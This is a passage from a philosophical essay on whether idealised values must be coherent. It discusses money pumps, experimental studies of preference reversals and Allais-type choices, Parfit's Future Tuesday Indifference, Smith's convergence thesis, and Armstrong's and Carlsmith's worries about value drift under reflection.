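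She is probably surer that she prefers C to C with 30 dollars less than she is of any preference between two different jobs, perhaps because the comparison is so much easier. The job is the same and she has less money, so there is nothing to weigh on the other side. That gives her a good reason to avoid the round trip, but it doesn't tell her which of her preferences among the jobs is mistaken, or that any of them is.

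The doubt is harder to answer when a person is incoherent about money. Suppose someone is indifferent between an apple and 1 dollar, and also between an apple and 2 dollars. A trader could sell her an apple for 1.99 dollars and buy it back for 1.01. She would count each trade as a small gain but end up 98 cents poorer. Trades in the other direction could make her richer, since she would also buy an apple for 1 dollar and sell it for 2. Trades that she doesn't mind could take her from any sum of money to any other. If we conclude that all these sums are worth the same to her, she hasn't lost anything by her own standards.

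The problem also seems to spread to other goods. If a loaf of bread is worth 2 dollars to her, it is worth both one apple and two. Someone who really valued everything equally would have no reason to become more coherent, or at least no more reason than to become less coherent.

But this conclusion follows only if we assume that indifference is transitive and chain her indifferences together. She may refuse to do that and still prefer 2 dollars to 1. The trades show that someone could move her from any sum to any other, not that she doesn't care where she ends up. Her incoherence may also be limited to a few matters. A commenter on Thornley's post observes that an AI system could be coherent about everything except one trivial matter that never comes up. No utility function would represent all its preferences, but this would hardly matter in practice. Likewise, someone whose preferences are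 incoherent only about apples can lose money only to people who trade in apples.

So the loss can be bad by her own standards, because most of her preferences about money are coherent. For the same reason, she needn't reform all her values to prevent it.

### What happens when incoherence costs money

Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016), in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, looked for evidence that incoherence costs people money. They found 107 articles on money pumps and intransitive preferences, but none showed anyone continually exploiting a real person's intransitive choices among three or more options.

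They also looked at preference reversals, in which people choose one option but put a higher price on the other. In a well-known experiment, one bet gave a 35 in 36 chance of winning 4 dollars and the other an 11 in 36 chance of winning 16 dollars, each with a small loss otherwise. The two bets are worth almost the same on average, about 3.85 dollars. Many people chose the safer bet but asked a higher price for the riskier one.

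If a person's prices for two bets contradict her preference between them, a trader can exploit her through arbitrage, by buying and selling at her own prices. Suppose she prefers the safer bet but prices it at 3 dollars and the riskier one at 5. The trader sells her the riskier bet for 5 dollars, then offers to swap it for the safer one, which she accepts because she prefers it. The trader then buys the safer bet back for 3 dollars, leaving her with no bet and 2 dollars less.

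Of the 1,036 articles on preference reversals that Arkes and colleagues found, only four tested whether people who reversed their preferences lost money as a result. In three of the four, reversals became much rarer after arbitrage. Cherry, Crocker and Shogren found reversals in 33 per cent of cases at first. The rate halved after three rounds of arbitrage and was below 5 per cent after the ninth. Chu and Chu allowed some groups at most two arbitrage trades, and total reversals in those groups fell from 39 to 5. In a group with no limit, they fell from 55 to 1 after three trades. Cherry and Shogren found that reversals disappeared in all but 2 of 54 participants after three rounds. In the fourth study, by Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien, reversals were already uncommon and didn't become rarer, although the average cost of each one fell by 39 per cent.

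Perhaps so many articles reported no victims because incoherence rarely does people much harm, or because people drop their incoherence as soon as it starts to harm them. The second explanation fits the laboratory results better, because reversals were often common before arbitrage and became rare soon afterwards. Outside the laboratory, few people meet a trader who knows exactly where their preferences clash, so the first explanation could still be true of ordinary life. The review gives only limited support to either, because researchers had so seldom tested whether incoherence left people worse off. None of the four experiments used a cycle like the job chooser's.

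People learn to be consistent less reliably when nobody exploits them. Several studies without arbitrage found that preference reversals declined with experience or with real money at stake, but Loomes, Starmer and Sugden found no decline over six pairs of bets played for real money. Braga, Humphrey and Starmer found that market experience removed the usual reversal but made the opposite one, which is also inconsistent, more common.

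Even when people do become coherent, it isn't clear that their values have improved. Someone who first priced a bet at 5 dollars and later at 3 may have discovered what it was worth to her, or she may only have learned to name prices that a trader can't use against her. An idealiser would want to know which happened, but couldn't find out by counting reversals.

There is a little evidence about incoherent beliefs outside the laboratory. The survey, mostly of economists, that Gigerenzer cited in discussing accuracy also covered a real decision, whether to be screened for prostate cancer. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016), in *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians*, found no sign that inconsistent beliefs about screening affected whether men had the test. Advice from doctors and relatives mattered more. Because the study looked at only one decision, and at beliefs rather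 than preferences, it provides little evidence about cyclic preferences.

Coherent people can do much worse than incoherent ones. Arkes and colleagues point out that someone who is 99 per cent sure HIV doesn't cause AIDS, and sees a 1 per cent chance that it does, is perfectly coherent. They cite an estimate that a similar belief within Thabo Mbeki's South African government led to about 330,000 deaths by delaying treatment.

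### Values that nobody trades on

The argument from loss has a further problem when applied to idealised values, because the job chooser's idealised self exists only in a theory and no recruiter can take 30 dollars from her. If losing money is the only thing wrong with having cyclic preferences, then nothing is wrong with the idealised self having them.

Gustafsson would reject this reasoning, because he never claimed that people with cyclic preferences actually lose money. He claims only that such a person would, in some *possible* situation, knowingly pay for something she could have kept for nothing, and he takes this as a sign that her preferences are irrational, however small the payment. His version of the argument does apply to idealised values, and the experiments don't refute it. But it treats the loss only as evidence of a fault, and someone who thinks that a cycle can be harmless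 may ask what the fault is. She could accept everything Gustafsson says about the recruiter and conclude only that cyclic preferences are a bad guide to a series of choices made one at a time.

Gustafsson's argument also requires that someone could act on the preferences. He discusses cycles that include a preference no choice could test, because the description of an option specifies what the alternative was. He replies that we should describe options by what a person may rationally care about. If she cares about not being a coward, for example, we should mention cowardice and leave out the alternative, and she can then face a real choice. This may work for these cases, but many values concern things that nobody can choose. A historian might have cyclic preferences among three ways the Roman Empire could have ended. Nobody can offer her a trade between them, so it is hard to see how a money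 pump could show that she is irrational.

The practical argument applies again when somebody acts on idealised values. If the actual job chooser asked her idealised self about each swap separately and followed the advice, she would lose 30 dollars. She could avoid this by asking about the whole series at once. Gustafsson describes a rule for choosing among options in a cycle. The rule excludes an option if some other option is better than it and better than everything it beats. Suppose the options are jobs A, B and C, and job A with 10 dollars less. Job A with 10 dollars less beats only B, and job A beats both of these, so the rule excludes A with 10 dollars less and allows the other three. An adviser with cyclic values could therefore recommend any of the three jobs without recommending that she pay for one she already has.

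Gustafsson shows that people who apply this rule anew at every step can still end up paying. But a trustee who picks a job for her once and signs the contract has no further steps to take, so he avoids the loss even though her preferences remain circular.

The wish to avoid loss therefore can't justify requiring all idealised values to be coherent. At most it supports removing cycles from values that will guide a long series of separate decisions, especially if different people will make them and nobody can settle the whole plan in advance. Even then it gives almost no reason to fill in gaps in those values, because whoever decides can avoid loss by keeping a record of what they have turned down.

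## Does coherence single out one set of values?

Suppose the job chooser, who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, decides to remove this cycle, perhaps because her values will guide a long series of decisions. She must give up at least one of these preferences, but she can do so in several ways that produce coherent rankings with different jobs at the top. She therefore needs something besides coherence to choose among them.

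### Repairing the cycle

She might try to change as little as possible. Leaving ties aside, three jobs can be ranked in six ways, and three of those rankings reverse only one of her preferences.

| New ranking | Preference she reverses | Best job |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | C over A | A |
| B, C, A | A over B | B |
| C, A, B | B over C | C |

Each job comes first in one of these rankings, so a policy of making the smallest change doesn't help her choose. She could also become indifferent among all three jobs, and her preferences would still be transitive and complete.

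Alternatively, she could replace her rule with a fixed exchange rate between pay and interest. If one point of interest rating is worth r dollars a year to her, a job's score is its pay plus r times its interest rating, and she prefers the job with the higher score. To keep her old preferences, she would need the following rates.

| Preference | Condition | Rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60,000 + 8r > 60,700 + 6r | r above 350 |
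| B over C | 60,700 + 6r > 61,600 + 4r | r above 450 |
| C over A | 61,600 + 4r > 60,000 + 8r | r below 400 |

No rate is both above 450 and below 400, so she can't keep all three. If her rate is above 400 dollars a point, A has the highest score, and if it is below 400, C does. B never comes first. A job halfway between A and C would pay 60,800 dollars and rate 6 for interest. Its score would be the average of A's and C's scores, so it could never beat both, and B would score lower than this job because it has the same interest rating and pays 100 dollars less.

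Her method of repair therefore affects the answer even before she picks a rate. If she only wants to reverse as few preferences as possible, B is as good a candidate as the other two, but requiring a fixed rate rules B out, even though both methods give her coherent preferences.

She could also drop her weakest preference, but she would need a way to measure strength. One measure is how much a salary would have to change to reverse the preference. By that measure, her preference for B over C is the weakest, because raising C's salary by only 100 dollars would reverse it. Dropping it puts C first. But she might instead measure strength by how sure she feels, and she might be surest of that preference because she has done both jobs.

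Or an adviser could ask her about two pairs and work out the third by transitivity. If he asks about A and B, and then about B and C, he will conclude that A is her best job. If he asks about B and C, and then about C and A, he will conclude that B is. Although she would answer every question sincerely, his choice of questions would decide which job she ended up with.

A defender of coherence can reply that nobody has only three preferences. Suppose the job chooser once turned down an extra 420 dollars a year to move to a project that was one point less interesting. If she trades interest for money at a fixed rate, a point is worth more than 420 dollars a year to her, which puts A first. Her other attitudes can help in this way, and both Smith and Street appeal to a person's whole outlook. But she could just as coherently decide that she was wrong to turn the offer down. By considering more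 preferences, she can see which combinations she can't keep, but she still has to decide which preferences in them to trust.

There may also be a fact about what she would pay for interesting work if she had time to think about it, as with the car buyer and safety. One repair would then be right because it matched that fact, but the other repairs would be no less coherent.

### Coherent eccentrics

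The job chooser's possible rankings are all sensible, but other coherent values seem absurd or terrible. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his pleasures and pains in the usual way, except that he doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on any other day. Allan Gibbard imagined a coherent version of the Roman emperor Caligula who wants above all to make other people suffer.

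A simple utility function can represent the preferences of Parfit's man. It scores each day's pain from 0 to 10 and adds up the scores for every day except Tuesdays, and he prefers the lower total. Pain of 9 on Tuesday adds nothing, while pain of 3 on Wednesday adds 3, so he chooses the pain on Tuesday. His preferences contain no cycles or gaps, and he can rank gambles by their average totals.

Smith's stricter idea of coherence might exclude this man, because his exception for Tuesdays looks ad hoc and a concern for pain on every day would be more unified. But it doesn't exclude Caligula, because one very general desire justifies everything he does. If unity made values better, Caligula's values would be better than those of most decent people, who care about their families, their promises, strangers and much else without any single desire to explain it all.

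Street accepts that such people could exist without making any mistake. On her view, a person's reasons follow from that person's own standpoint, so Caligula has reason to torture people if nothing in his outlook counts against it. Other people still have reason to stop him, because their reasons follow from their own values. Her paper "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" also argues that Parfit's man seems less irrational when we imagine him in detail.

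In *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), the philosopher Richard Chappell recounts Street's argument and objects to it. One can imagine the man in at least three ways. He may be indifferent only in advance, so that when Tuesday begins he starts to care and bitterly regrets having booked a painful operation for that day. His preferences then conflict from one day to the next. Street instead imagines a man she calls Indy, who remains indifferent during Tuesday itself. He feels the pain but stays calm, like a monk walking on hot coals, so perhaps he doesn't suffer from it in the ordinary way.

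Chappell replies that Indy doesn't really care what day it is. If Indy were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could notice that he no longer minded pain and work out that it was Tuesday. He may therefore be responding to a difference in how pain feels on Tuesdays. Chappell imagines a third man to test indifference to Tuesdays as such. This man's pain feels the same every day, and he discounts it on Tuesdays only because it is Tuesday.

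Chappell then offers Indy a choice. A machine can give Indy intense suffering on Tuesday, if necessary by making him believe that it is Wednesday, or moderate suffering on Wednesday. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he isn't really indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, Chappell thinks he no longer seems reasonable.

This is a good objection to Street's attempt to make the case seem less strange, but she doesn't need that attempt. She could say that the third man has no reason to choose Wednesday, and that we find this hard to believe because we care about our own Tuesdays. People who think he is making a mistake need an explanation other than incoherence, since his preferences are as coherent as before. They can't easily appeal to ignorance either, because he may know exactly how the pain will feel.

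A theory of idealised values should say what makes values idealised for anyone, so Parfit's man matters even if nobody has met someone like him. A more ordinary case is a man of 30 who doesn't care what happens to him after 70. He could be just as coherent as Parfit's man, and people rather like him aren't hard to find.

### Would fully rational people agree?

Smith recalls that when he wrote *The Moral Problem*, he accepted that people could want very different things without their desires being any less general, coherent or unified. He worried that this would make morality relative to each person, so he added that desires are free from rational criticism only if all fully rational people would come to share them.

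This condition matters because Smith distinguishes the reasons that motivate people, which depend on their own desires, from normative reasons, which depend on what a fully rational agent would want them to do (Hubin 1999, *Converging on values*). If every fully rational agent would want Caligula to stop, he has a normative reason to stop, whatever he wants now.

Smith claims that people have normative reasons only if fully rational people would converge in their desires, and that we can be fairly confident that they would. Sobel argues that Smith doesn't adequately justify either claim.

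Smith can reconcile the first claim with differences in taste, such as a woman's love of pineapple, which gives her a reason to eat it whether or not anyone else wants any. He expected rational people to share moral desires, such as the desire that people flourish or that they receive equal concern and respect, and also some version of a desire to satisfy whatever desires one happens to have. They could then all agree that someone with her tastes should eat pineapple.

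This answer is a problem for anyone who hopes that convergence will settle the job chooser's values. Even if everyone agreed completely about morality, including that she should get what she most wants, she would still have the same three preferences, and the agreement wouldn't settle which job she most wants.

The second claim is harder to assess, since nobody has ever met a fully rational person. Moral argument has often led people to agree, for example that slavery is wrong, but they usually shared some concern to begin with, such as a concern for fairness or for suffering. Caligula has neither concern. He already knows what his victims feel, and his desires already fit together, so it is hard to see what argument would change his mind.

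Whether Caligula refutes Smith depends on whether Smith needs contingent or necessary convergence, and Smith notes that critics disagreed about which he meant. Contingent convergence requires only that all *actual* people would converge, so an imaginary Caligula is no counterexample. But actual people might converge because they have similar brains and upbringings, in which case people with different brains could be just as coherent and want something else. If convergence is necessary, all *possible* rational people must converge, and a single possible Caligula would refute the claim. Smith would then have to deny that Caligula is fully rational, and he couldn't do this just by pointing to conflicts among Caligula's desires.

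Smith now thinks that the route he took in the book "leads to a dead end". He still believes that morality is objective, but he now starts from the nature of agents, who can know what the world is like and satisfy their desires in it. He argues that all agents who can reflect are subject to deontological requirements, which are roughly rules about how people may act that don't depend only on results. If Smith is right, these requirements apply to Caligula because he is an agent, however coherent his desires are.

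### Small steps to a strange place

Even the same person might end up with different values depending on how she reflected. In a 2013 post called *Mahatma Armstrong*, Stuart Armstrong imagines how this could go wrong for him. He starts out wanting to be more altruistic and can change his own motives, so each version of him decides what the next will value.

| Version | What he decides |
|---|---|
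| Armstrong 1 | To value other humans more |
| Armstrong 2 | To be perfectly altruistic towards humans, and to care more about animals |
| Armstrong 3 | To care equally about all sentient creatures, because he can't justify favouring some |
| Armstrong 4 | To care about all living things, because sentience is hard to define |
| Armstrong 5 | To care about everything worthwhile, including art, because the line between living and non-living things is unclear |
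| Armstrong 6 | To care about everything, because anything may be beautiful to someone |
| Armstrong 7 | To destroy all life and preserve the objects that remain, because animals kill one another and damage valuable rocks |

Armstrong claims only that something like this could happen, not that it would. Each version approves of the next change, but the first would be horrified by the last. So approval between versions isn't transitive, even if each version's own preferences are.

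The wish for coherence also seems to drive many of the steps. Armstrong 3 and his successors each notice a distinction they can't defend and replace it with a wider concern, much as Smith's deliberator replaces several specific desires with a general one. If more general desires are always better, it is hard to say where Armstrong should have stopped.

Armstrong responds that his initial values should take priority when there is a large conflict. He doesn't count it in favour of Armstrong 7's values that they developed from his own, since torture could also make him accept almost any values. He then considers the objection that torture is different, because he would reach Armstrong 7's values by following the path he wanted to follow. He answers that, now that he knows where the path leads, he wants to follow a different one.

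Some readers of the post replied that the versions of Armstrong reason badly. Sentience may have no sharp boundary, but that doesn't make a cow and a cabbage equally sentient, just as the lack of a sharp boundary between a grain of sand and a heap doesn't make them the same. One commenter added that altruism needs some aim to determine who should benefit. An altruist who aims to reduce pain, for instance, has no reason to care about rocks.

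These replies are right about several of the steps, and an idealised person shouldn't make such mistakes. But some paths to strange values probably contain no mistake of this kind. For example, someone could move from caring most about humans to caring equally about all sentient creatures without making one. Many people would see that change as moral progress, while many others would see it as a loss.

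### Which process counts?

Perhaps some way of idealising people would avoid such trouble, but in *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith asks how anyone could show that it was the right one. He imagines a robot with the goal of making paperclips written directly into its program. Its designers could make it cleverer and better informed, and check that the goal stayed the same. People have no explicitly written goal to check, only a tangle of desires, intuitions and habits, and whatever the idealising process produces from these counts as their values. An idealiser therefore can't test the process by whether it preserved their values. If she is a subjectivist, she can't test it against independent facts about value either.

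Suppose an altruist learns that a novel regularly turns readers into egoists, and would do the same to him. The novel contains no falsehoods or obvious errors of logic. Should his idealised self read it? He now regards it as a kind of brainwashing, but after reading it he would say it had helped him see the truth. Even if his idealised self eventually reads every book, the order may matter, since reading this one first could change how he interprets the rest.

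Carlsmith considers three ways to choose a process for idealising a person's values. One is to choose it without relying on the person's attitudes, in which case full information is the most promising candidate. But if the facts she already knows can't settle what she should want for its own sake, it is hard to see why more facts would.

An idealiser could add more detailed instructions. Many philosophers recommend reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts her principles and her judgements about cases until they fit. She still has to decide how much weight to give simple principles relative to her judgements about cases. In science, we can favour the balance that has led to true theories. Carlsmith doubts that a subjectivist has any reason to use the same balance for values, where there is no independent truth to find.

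The next option is to use whatever method the person herself favours now. This fits subjectivism well, but she may be as divided about methods as she is about jobs. Her choice of method might also depend on arbitrary influences, such as what she had read lately or even the weather. She may also be wrong about which method to trust. If her favourite method would make her give up something she loves, she can reasonably start to doubt it.

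We can't find the right process for idealising a person by asking which one she would choose if she were idealised, because we would first need to know how to idealise her. We could require only that the process lead her to approve of it, but this is too easy to satisfy. Someone who has been brainwashed into caring only about paperclips may be glad of the brainwashing, because it led him to make paperclips.

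Stability under reflection has the same weakness. The altruist who became an egoist and the man who loves paperclips could both reflect by their own standards and decide to keep their values. So an idealiser who requires values to be stable as well as transitive could still get very different results from the same person.

It is also unclear when such a process would be finished. Suppose what is valuable for someone is whatever ten copies of her would agree on after a thousand years of thought. A hundred copies might notice something that the ten had missed, and a thousand copies might notice more.

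None of this proves that different processes would give different results. Carlsmith allows that they might all converge if people reflected for long enough. But convergence wouldn't always be a good sign. A commenter on Armstrong's post observes that if people who start with many different values all reach one of a few end points, the process may influence the outcome more than their starting values do. Another replies that a good process might well have far fewer satisfactory end points than starting points. To tell which is right about a given process, we would need to know why people ended up where they did.

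### Fewer steps or more answers

One response is to restrict how a person's values may change. Armstrong's preference for his initial values suggests a simple rule of rejecting any change that the person would object to now if they knew where it would lead. The commenter who spells out this rule says its main drawback is that a committed racist would never come to hold better values. The commenter also suggests allowing only two or three changes at a time. Starting from Armstrong 1, two changes would make him perfectly altruistic towards humans and more concerned about animals, and a third would make him care equally about all sentient creatures. Whether the third change goes too far depends on whether one thinks humans should come first.

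Another suggestion is to accept Armstrong 7's values if he can persuade Armstrong 1, his earlier self, to accept them. But he might do this by hypnosis or clever manipulation, so the commenters discuss banning any method that Armstrong 1 would consider unfair if he knew all the facts. One commenter objects that Armstrong 1 can't take in all the facts, so someone would have to pick out the morally relevant ones, and anyone who could do that would already have solved much of the problem.

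Another comment illustrates the difficulty with a joke. A man shows the seven steps to a young AI as an example of what to avoid. The AI asks which step was the first bad one and what general rule forbids it. The man isn't clever enough to answer, so he asks the AI to make him a little cleverer. The AI then asks him which ways of doing that are safe.

The joke is a little unfair, because people can rule out some steps without a general theory. Nearly everyone would exclude torture, hypnosis and plain errors of reasoning. This removes many of the worst results, but the novel and the disagreement about animals remain.

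The other response is to accept that a person's values can have more than one correct idealisation. The word "bald" has no exact boundary, yet some people are clearly bald. Similarly, there may be no fact about whether A or C is the best job for the job chooser, if she could reasonably settle on a rate above or below 400 dollars a point. This seems quite plausible, and she could probably live well with either job. A theory that allows several correct idealisations can still rule out many others. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely, for instance, that many of his possible idealised selves would devote themselves to eating bricks.

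But this second response depends on the first. If every process that leads to coherent and stable values is acceptable, then the correct answers for Stuart Armstrong may include destroying all life, and those for the job chooser include ranking jobs alphabetically after a visit to the hypnotist. To keep the number of answers reasonable, an idealiser has to say which changes a person's values may undergo, and that requires some standard besides coherence, such as good information, good reasons or the person's own approval.

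## Do people have coherent values on reflection?

A person's own approval is one standard that could narrow down her idealised values, and it might give a reason to require coherence after all. If people who notice a cycle in their preferences nearly always want to remove it, an idealiser who removes it is only doing what they would ask for. Economists and psychologists have tested whether people want this by showing them that their choices conflict and letting them choose again.

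### Savage corrects himself

In the best-known early case, at a symposium in Paris in 1952, the economist Maurice Allais gave Leonard Savage two hypothetical choices between gambles. Savage was there to present his version of expected utility theory, and he discussed choices of this kind in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). A person draws one of 100 tickets and wins the amount shown, in dollars.

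| Ticket | Gamble 1 | Gamble 2 | Gamble 3 | Gamble 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | 0 | 500,000 | 0 |
| 2 to 11 | 500,000 | 2,500,000 | 500,000 | 2,500,000 |
| 12 to 100 | 500,000 | 500,000 | 0 | 0 |

Many people prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, and so did Savage at first. But the two gambles in each pair pay the same if the ticket is between 12 and 100. On the other 11 tickets, Gamble 1 pays the same as Gamble 3, and Gamble 2 the same as Gamble 4. The independence condition, in a form that Savage called the sure-thing principle, therefore implies that anyone who prefers 1 to 2 should prefer 3 to 4.

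Savage kept his preference for Gamble 1, switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, and wrote that he had "corrected an error". He could also have become consistent by keeping Gamble 4 and switching from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2. Allais concluded instead that people can reasonably give special weight to being certain of a fortune, and that the principle should not rule this out.

Savage had a theory to defend, so his change of mind shows little about anyone else. MacCrimmon (1968) gave other people decisions in which they were likely to violate several of the standard conditions, discussed the conflicts with them, and let them change their answers. His work suggested that people find transitivity compelling and want to correct violations when someone points them out. But it is hard to tell whether they really agreed, because a person who has just heard an expert on decisions explain why her answers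 conflict may well change them out of politeness or embarrassment.

In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?*, Slovic and Tversky (1974) asked 29 people to make hypothetical choices like Allais's, then showed them arguments for and against what they had chosen. Few people changed their choices. The sample was small and no money was at stake, but these people resisted an explicit argument for the axiom. Because they also saw an argument against it, they had no obvious way to please the experimenters.

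The result has held up with more people and real payments. Humphrey and Kruse (2024), in *Who accepts Savage's axiom now?*, gave 147 people Allais-type choices and then presented the case for the sure-thing principle. The arguments produced no overall tendency to obey it. Before hearing them, people who broke the principle did so in no consistent direction, but afterwards their violations mostly followed the pattern Allais had defended. Reflection seems to have replaced careless violations with considered ones. If the violations were mistakes, reflection should have made them rarer.

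All this concerns independence, but the job chooser's problem is that her preferences form a cycle. They could satisfy or violate the sure-thing principle whether or not they were transitive.

### Second thoughts about retirement

The most favourable evidence on cycles comes from *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020), which asked 596 Cornell University students to make hypothetical choices between gambles on how much money they could spend each year in retirement. Two to four weeks later, 237 of them repeated the whole exercise.

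Many of the choices were reworded versions of others. For example, one version of a gamble might have two stages, each with a 50 per cent chance of success, and another a single stage with a 25 per cent chance. When a student had answered two versions differently, the experimenters showed both answers on one screen and asked whether it made sense to choose the same in both or differently. The student could then change either answer, both or neither. Students whose choices formed a cycle could rank the options in it, or decline to.

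Among the students who took part twice, cycles fell from 38.1 per cent of those possible to 5.3 per cent, and inconsistencies between different versions of a choice fell from 22.4 to 8.4 per cent. So for nearly all the conditions, these students mostly changed their choices rather than rejecting the condition.

Benjamin and colleagues admit that the question itself may have hinted that something was wrong, so they also asked students to reconsider pairs of answers that were already consistent. Students revised only 1.9 per cent of these, against 46.0 per cent of the inconsistent ones, so they weren't changing their answers merely because someone had asked. They may still have felt that a visible mismatch looked bad. But one consistency condition required them to ignore how things might have turned out instead, and their violations of it didn't become rarer over either session. If they had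 only wanted to look consistent, they would probably have corrected these too.

The fall in cycles to 5.3 per cent partly measures how many students were willing to rank the three options when offered the chance, because a ranking can't contain a cycle. That is still informative, since they were free to refuse. But the job chooser could also write down a ranking if an adviser handed her a form with three numbered lines, and she might still choose by her old rule the next day.

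Other researchers have let people revisit their choices without explaining any consistency condition to them. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) review several such experiments in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* and report that the revised choices tended to be closer to expected utility theory. These people can't simply have been obeying a principle, because nobody had told them one. But if a person never sees the principle, it is hard to say whether she prefers her second answer or has just given a different one.

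### Asking people which rules they want

One way around this is to ask people which principles they accept before they break any. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University. They presented six conditions, or axioms, as rules that could be used to choose for a participant. Someone who accepted transitivity, and then chose gamble A over B and B over C, would automatically get A instead of C if that decision counted for payment. Someone who declined the rule would choose between A and C herself.

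Participants also saw the opposite of each axiom. The opposite of transitivity was that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should get C rather than A, which is the job chooser's cycle. Of the participants, 83 per cent accepted transitivity and 11 per cent accepted the cyclic rule. Across all six axioms, about 85 per cent accepted the axiom and about 10 per cent accepted its opposite.

Everyone then made 33 choices between gambles, and people who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as people who hadn't. Finally, the experimenters showed participants each conflict between their choices and a rule they had accepted. Participants could drop the rule, change their choices, do both, or do neither. The table gives the percentage of conflicts that ended in each way.

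| Rule accepted | Conflicts | Left alone | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six axioms | 468 | 37 | 13 | 47 | 3 |
| Transitivity | 41 | 17 | 5 | 66 | 12 |
| Independence | 96 | 47 | 16 | 34 | 3 |
| The cyclic rule | 22 | 23 | 50 | 0 | 27 |

The results for transitivity favour defenders of coherence. People changed their choices to fit the rule in two-thirds of the conflicts and dropped the rule in only 5 per cent. The few who had accepted the cyclic rule never changed their choices to fit it, and dropped it half the time. Since the screens used the same wording for both rules, a general urge to follow rules can't explain the difference. Only 41 conflicts involved transitivity, though, and some came from the same people.

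Independence did worse. Nielsen and Rehbeck tested it again online with 500 people, who changed their choices to fit independence in 31 per cent of conflicts and to fit its opposite at the same rate. Many were probably confused or not paying attention, and if so, their revisions in favour of independence are poor evidence that they agreed with it.

The online participants also took a test of how well they resist tempting wrong answers. Among those who scored below average, 36 per cent of decisions, whether or not the person revised, ended with choices that fitted independence, and 17 per cent ended with the person dropping the rule. Among those who scored above average, the figures were 27 and 30 per cent. People who sided with the rule made their first click after 28 seconds on average, compared with 41 seconds for people who dropped it. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that the quick responders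 may have preferred the rule more strongly, and warn against drawing strong conclusions from a correlation. Still, these figures are awkward for an idealiser who expects careful thought to lead people to independence.

More than a third of conflicts in the laboratory remained unresolved. Tiredness may explain some of them, because people left 31 per cent of conflicts alone at their first opportunity to revise for an axiom and 40 per cent at their last, although that difference could be due to chance. In a version where declining a rule cost a dollar, the share left alone rose from 33 to 65 per cent. People who leave a conflict alone because they are tired haven't decided that they are happy to be incoherent.

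Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, re-examined the laboratory data. The original analysis had pooled the six axioms and treated repeated answers from one person as independent. When they analysed each axiom separately and accounted for the repeated answers, they found that people revised their choices to fit the axiom more often than to fit its opposite for only two of the six. These were transitivity and the condition that the polite guest broke by taking a 100-gram slice of cake from a plate of three but not from a plate of two.

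They then tested the guest's condition on 451 people online. People who accepted the condition but broke it corrected 21 per cent of their violations on average, while those who accepted its opposite but broke that corrected 7 per cent. That difference is clear, but by the same measure people in the original laboratory had corrected about 71 per cent. Of the online participants, 78 per cent accepted the condition and 51 per cent accepted its opposite, so at least 29 per cent must have accepted both, which is hard to treat as a considered view about rational choice.

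Bayle and colleagues offer two explanations for the weaker results on independence. People may understand it and reject it, or they may find it too complicated to see that they have broken it. An idealiser who imposes independence would override the values of people who reject it, but a clearer explanation might change the minds of people who haven't seen that they broke it. The experiments with Allais's choices support the first explanation, since people there had read the arguments. For some other axioms there is too little evidence. For example, only seven conflicts involved the opposite of the rule that people should choose the same gamble each time the same choice comes up, so a comparison with it could hardly have revealed a difference.

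### Breaking a rule on purpose

The designs so far may have made the axioms look better than they are, because almost anything would seem sensible next to the cyclic rule. Herweg and colleagues therefore left out the opposite rules and called each axiom a "choice assistant". They also made it easier to see why someone might want to break an axiom. In one of their examples, the computer draws a number to decide which column applies, and the three gambles pay these amounts in euros.

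| Gamble | 40% chance | 30% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 24 | 5 | 5 |
| Q | 14 | 14 | 3 |
| R | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Someone who hates regret might choose Q over P, because with P she could get 5 euros and see that Q would have paid 14. She might choose R over Q, because with Q she could get 3 euros and see that R would have paid 9. And she might choose P over R, because with R she could get 9 euros and see that P would have paid 24. When Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (1991) gave 100 people these choices with smaller prizes, 21 chose in this cycle.

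Herweg and colleagues tested 237 people at the University of Bonn on four axioms. Of these people, 68 per cent accepted transitivity, but only 40 per cent accepted the principle behind Savage's tickets. After choosing between gambles, everyone reviewed all their choices under each axiom together and could change anything. The researchers counted a violation as a *mistake* if the person ended up accepting the axiom and obeying it, and as *intentional* if she ended up declining the axiom and still breaking it. About 70 per cent of the violations that fitted either definition were intentional. The figure was 73 per cent for transitivity and 91 per cent for the principle behind Savage's tickets.

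Much of the apparent contradiction with the earlier results comes from whom the researchers counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck offered revisions only to people who had accepted an axiom, so they learned nothing about those who had turned it down. When Herweg and colleagues applied the same restriction to their own data, the intentional share for transitivity fell from 73 to 43 per cent. Either choice can skew the result, because excluding people who decline an axiom removes its most likely critics, while including them counts people who may have declined for some other reason.

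One such reason is that people like to choose for themselves. A woman could decline the choice assistant because she didn't want a computer to pick her gamble, break transitivity without noticing, and skip the button that would have let her change her answers. She would count as breaking transitivity intentionally. Herweg and colleagues worried about this kind of inertia, and found that people in the intentional group had changed their minds about an axiom in 29 per cent of cases, against 3 per cent in the mistake group. That shows that some people actively rejected an axiom, but in about 70 per cent of the intentional cases the person had declined the axiom from the start and never changed her mind.

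Even people who really do reject transitivity may not be rejecting coherence. If the regretful gambler cares about what she turned down, she can redescribe her options, as the polite guest could, so that her choices contain no cycle. But regret can't be the whole explanation. The researchers showed another 112 people a plainer display that didn't show how the gambles' payments lined up, and 83 per cent of the clear violations of transitivity were still intentional by the researchers' definition.

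So people who already accept transitivity will often correct their choices when they see a conflict, but a fair number of others seem content to leave a cycle in place. The evidence that people correct violations of independence is weaker still. An idealiser therefore has reason to show the job chooser her cycle and ask what she wants to do, but not to assume she would remove it.

### Orderly answers from an arbitrary start

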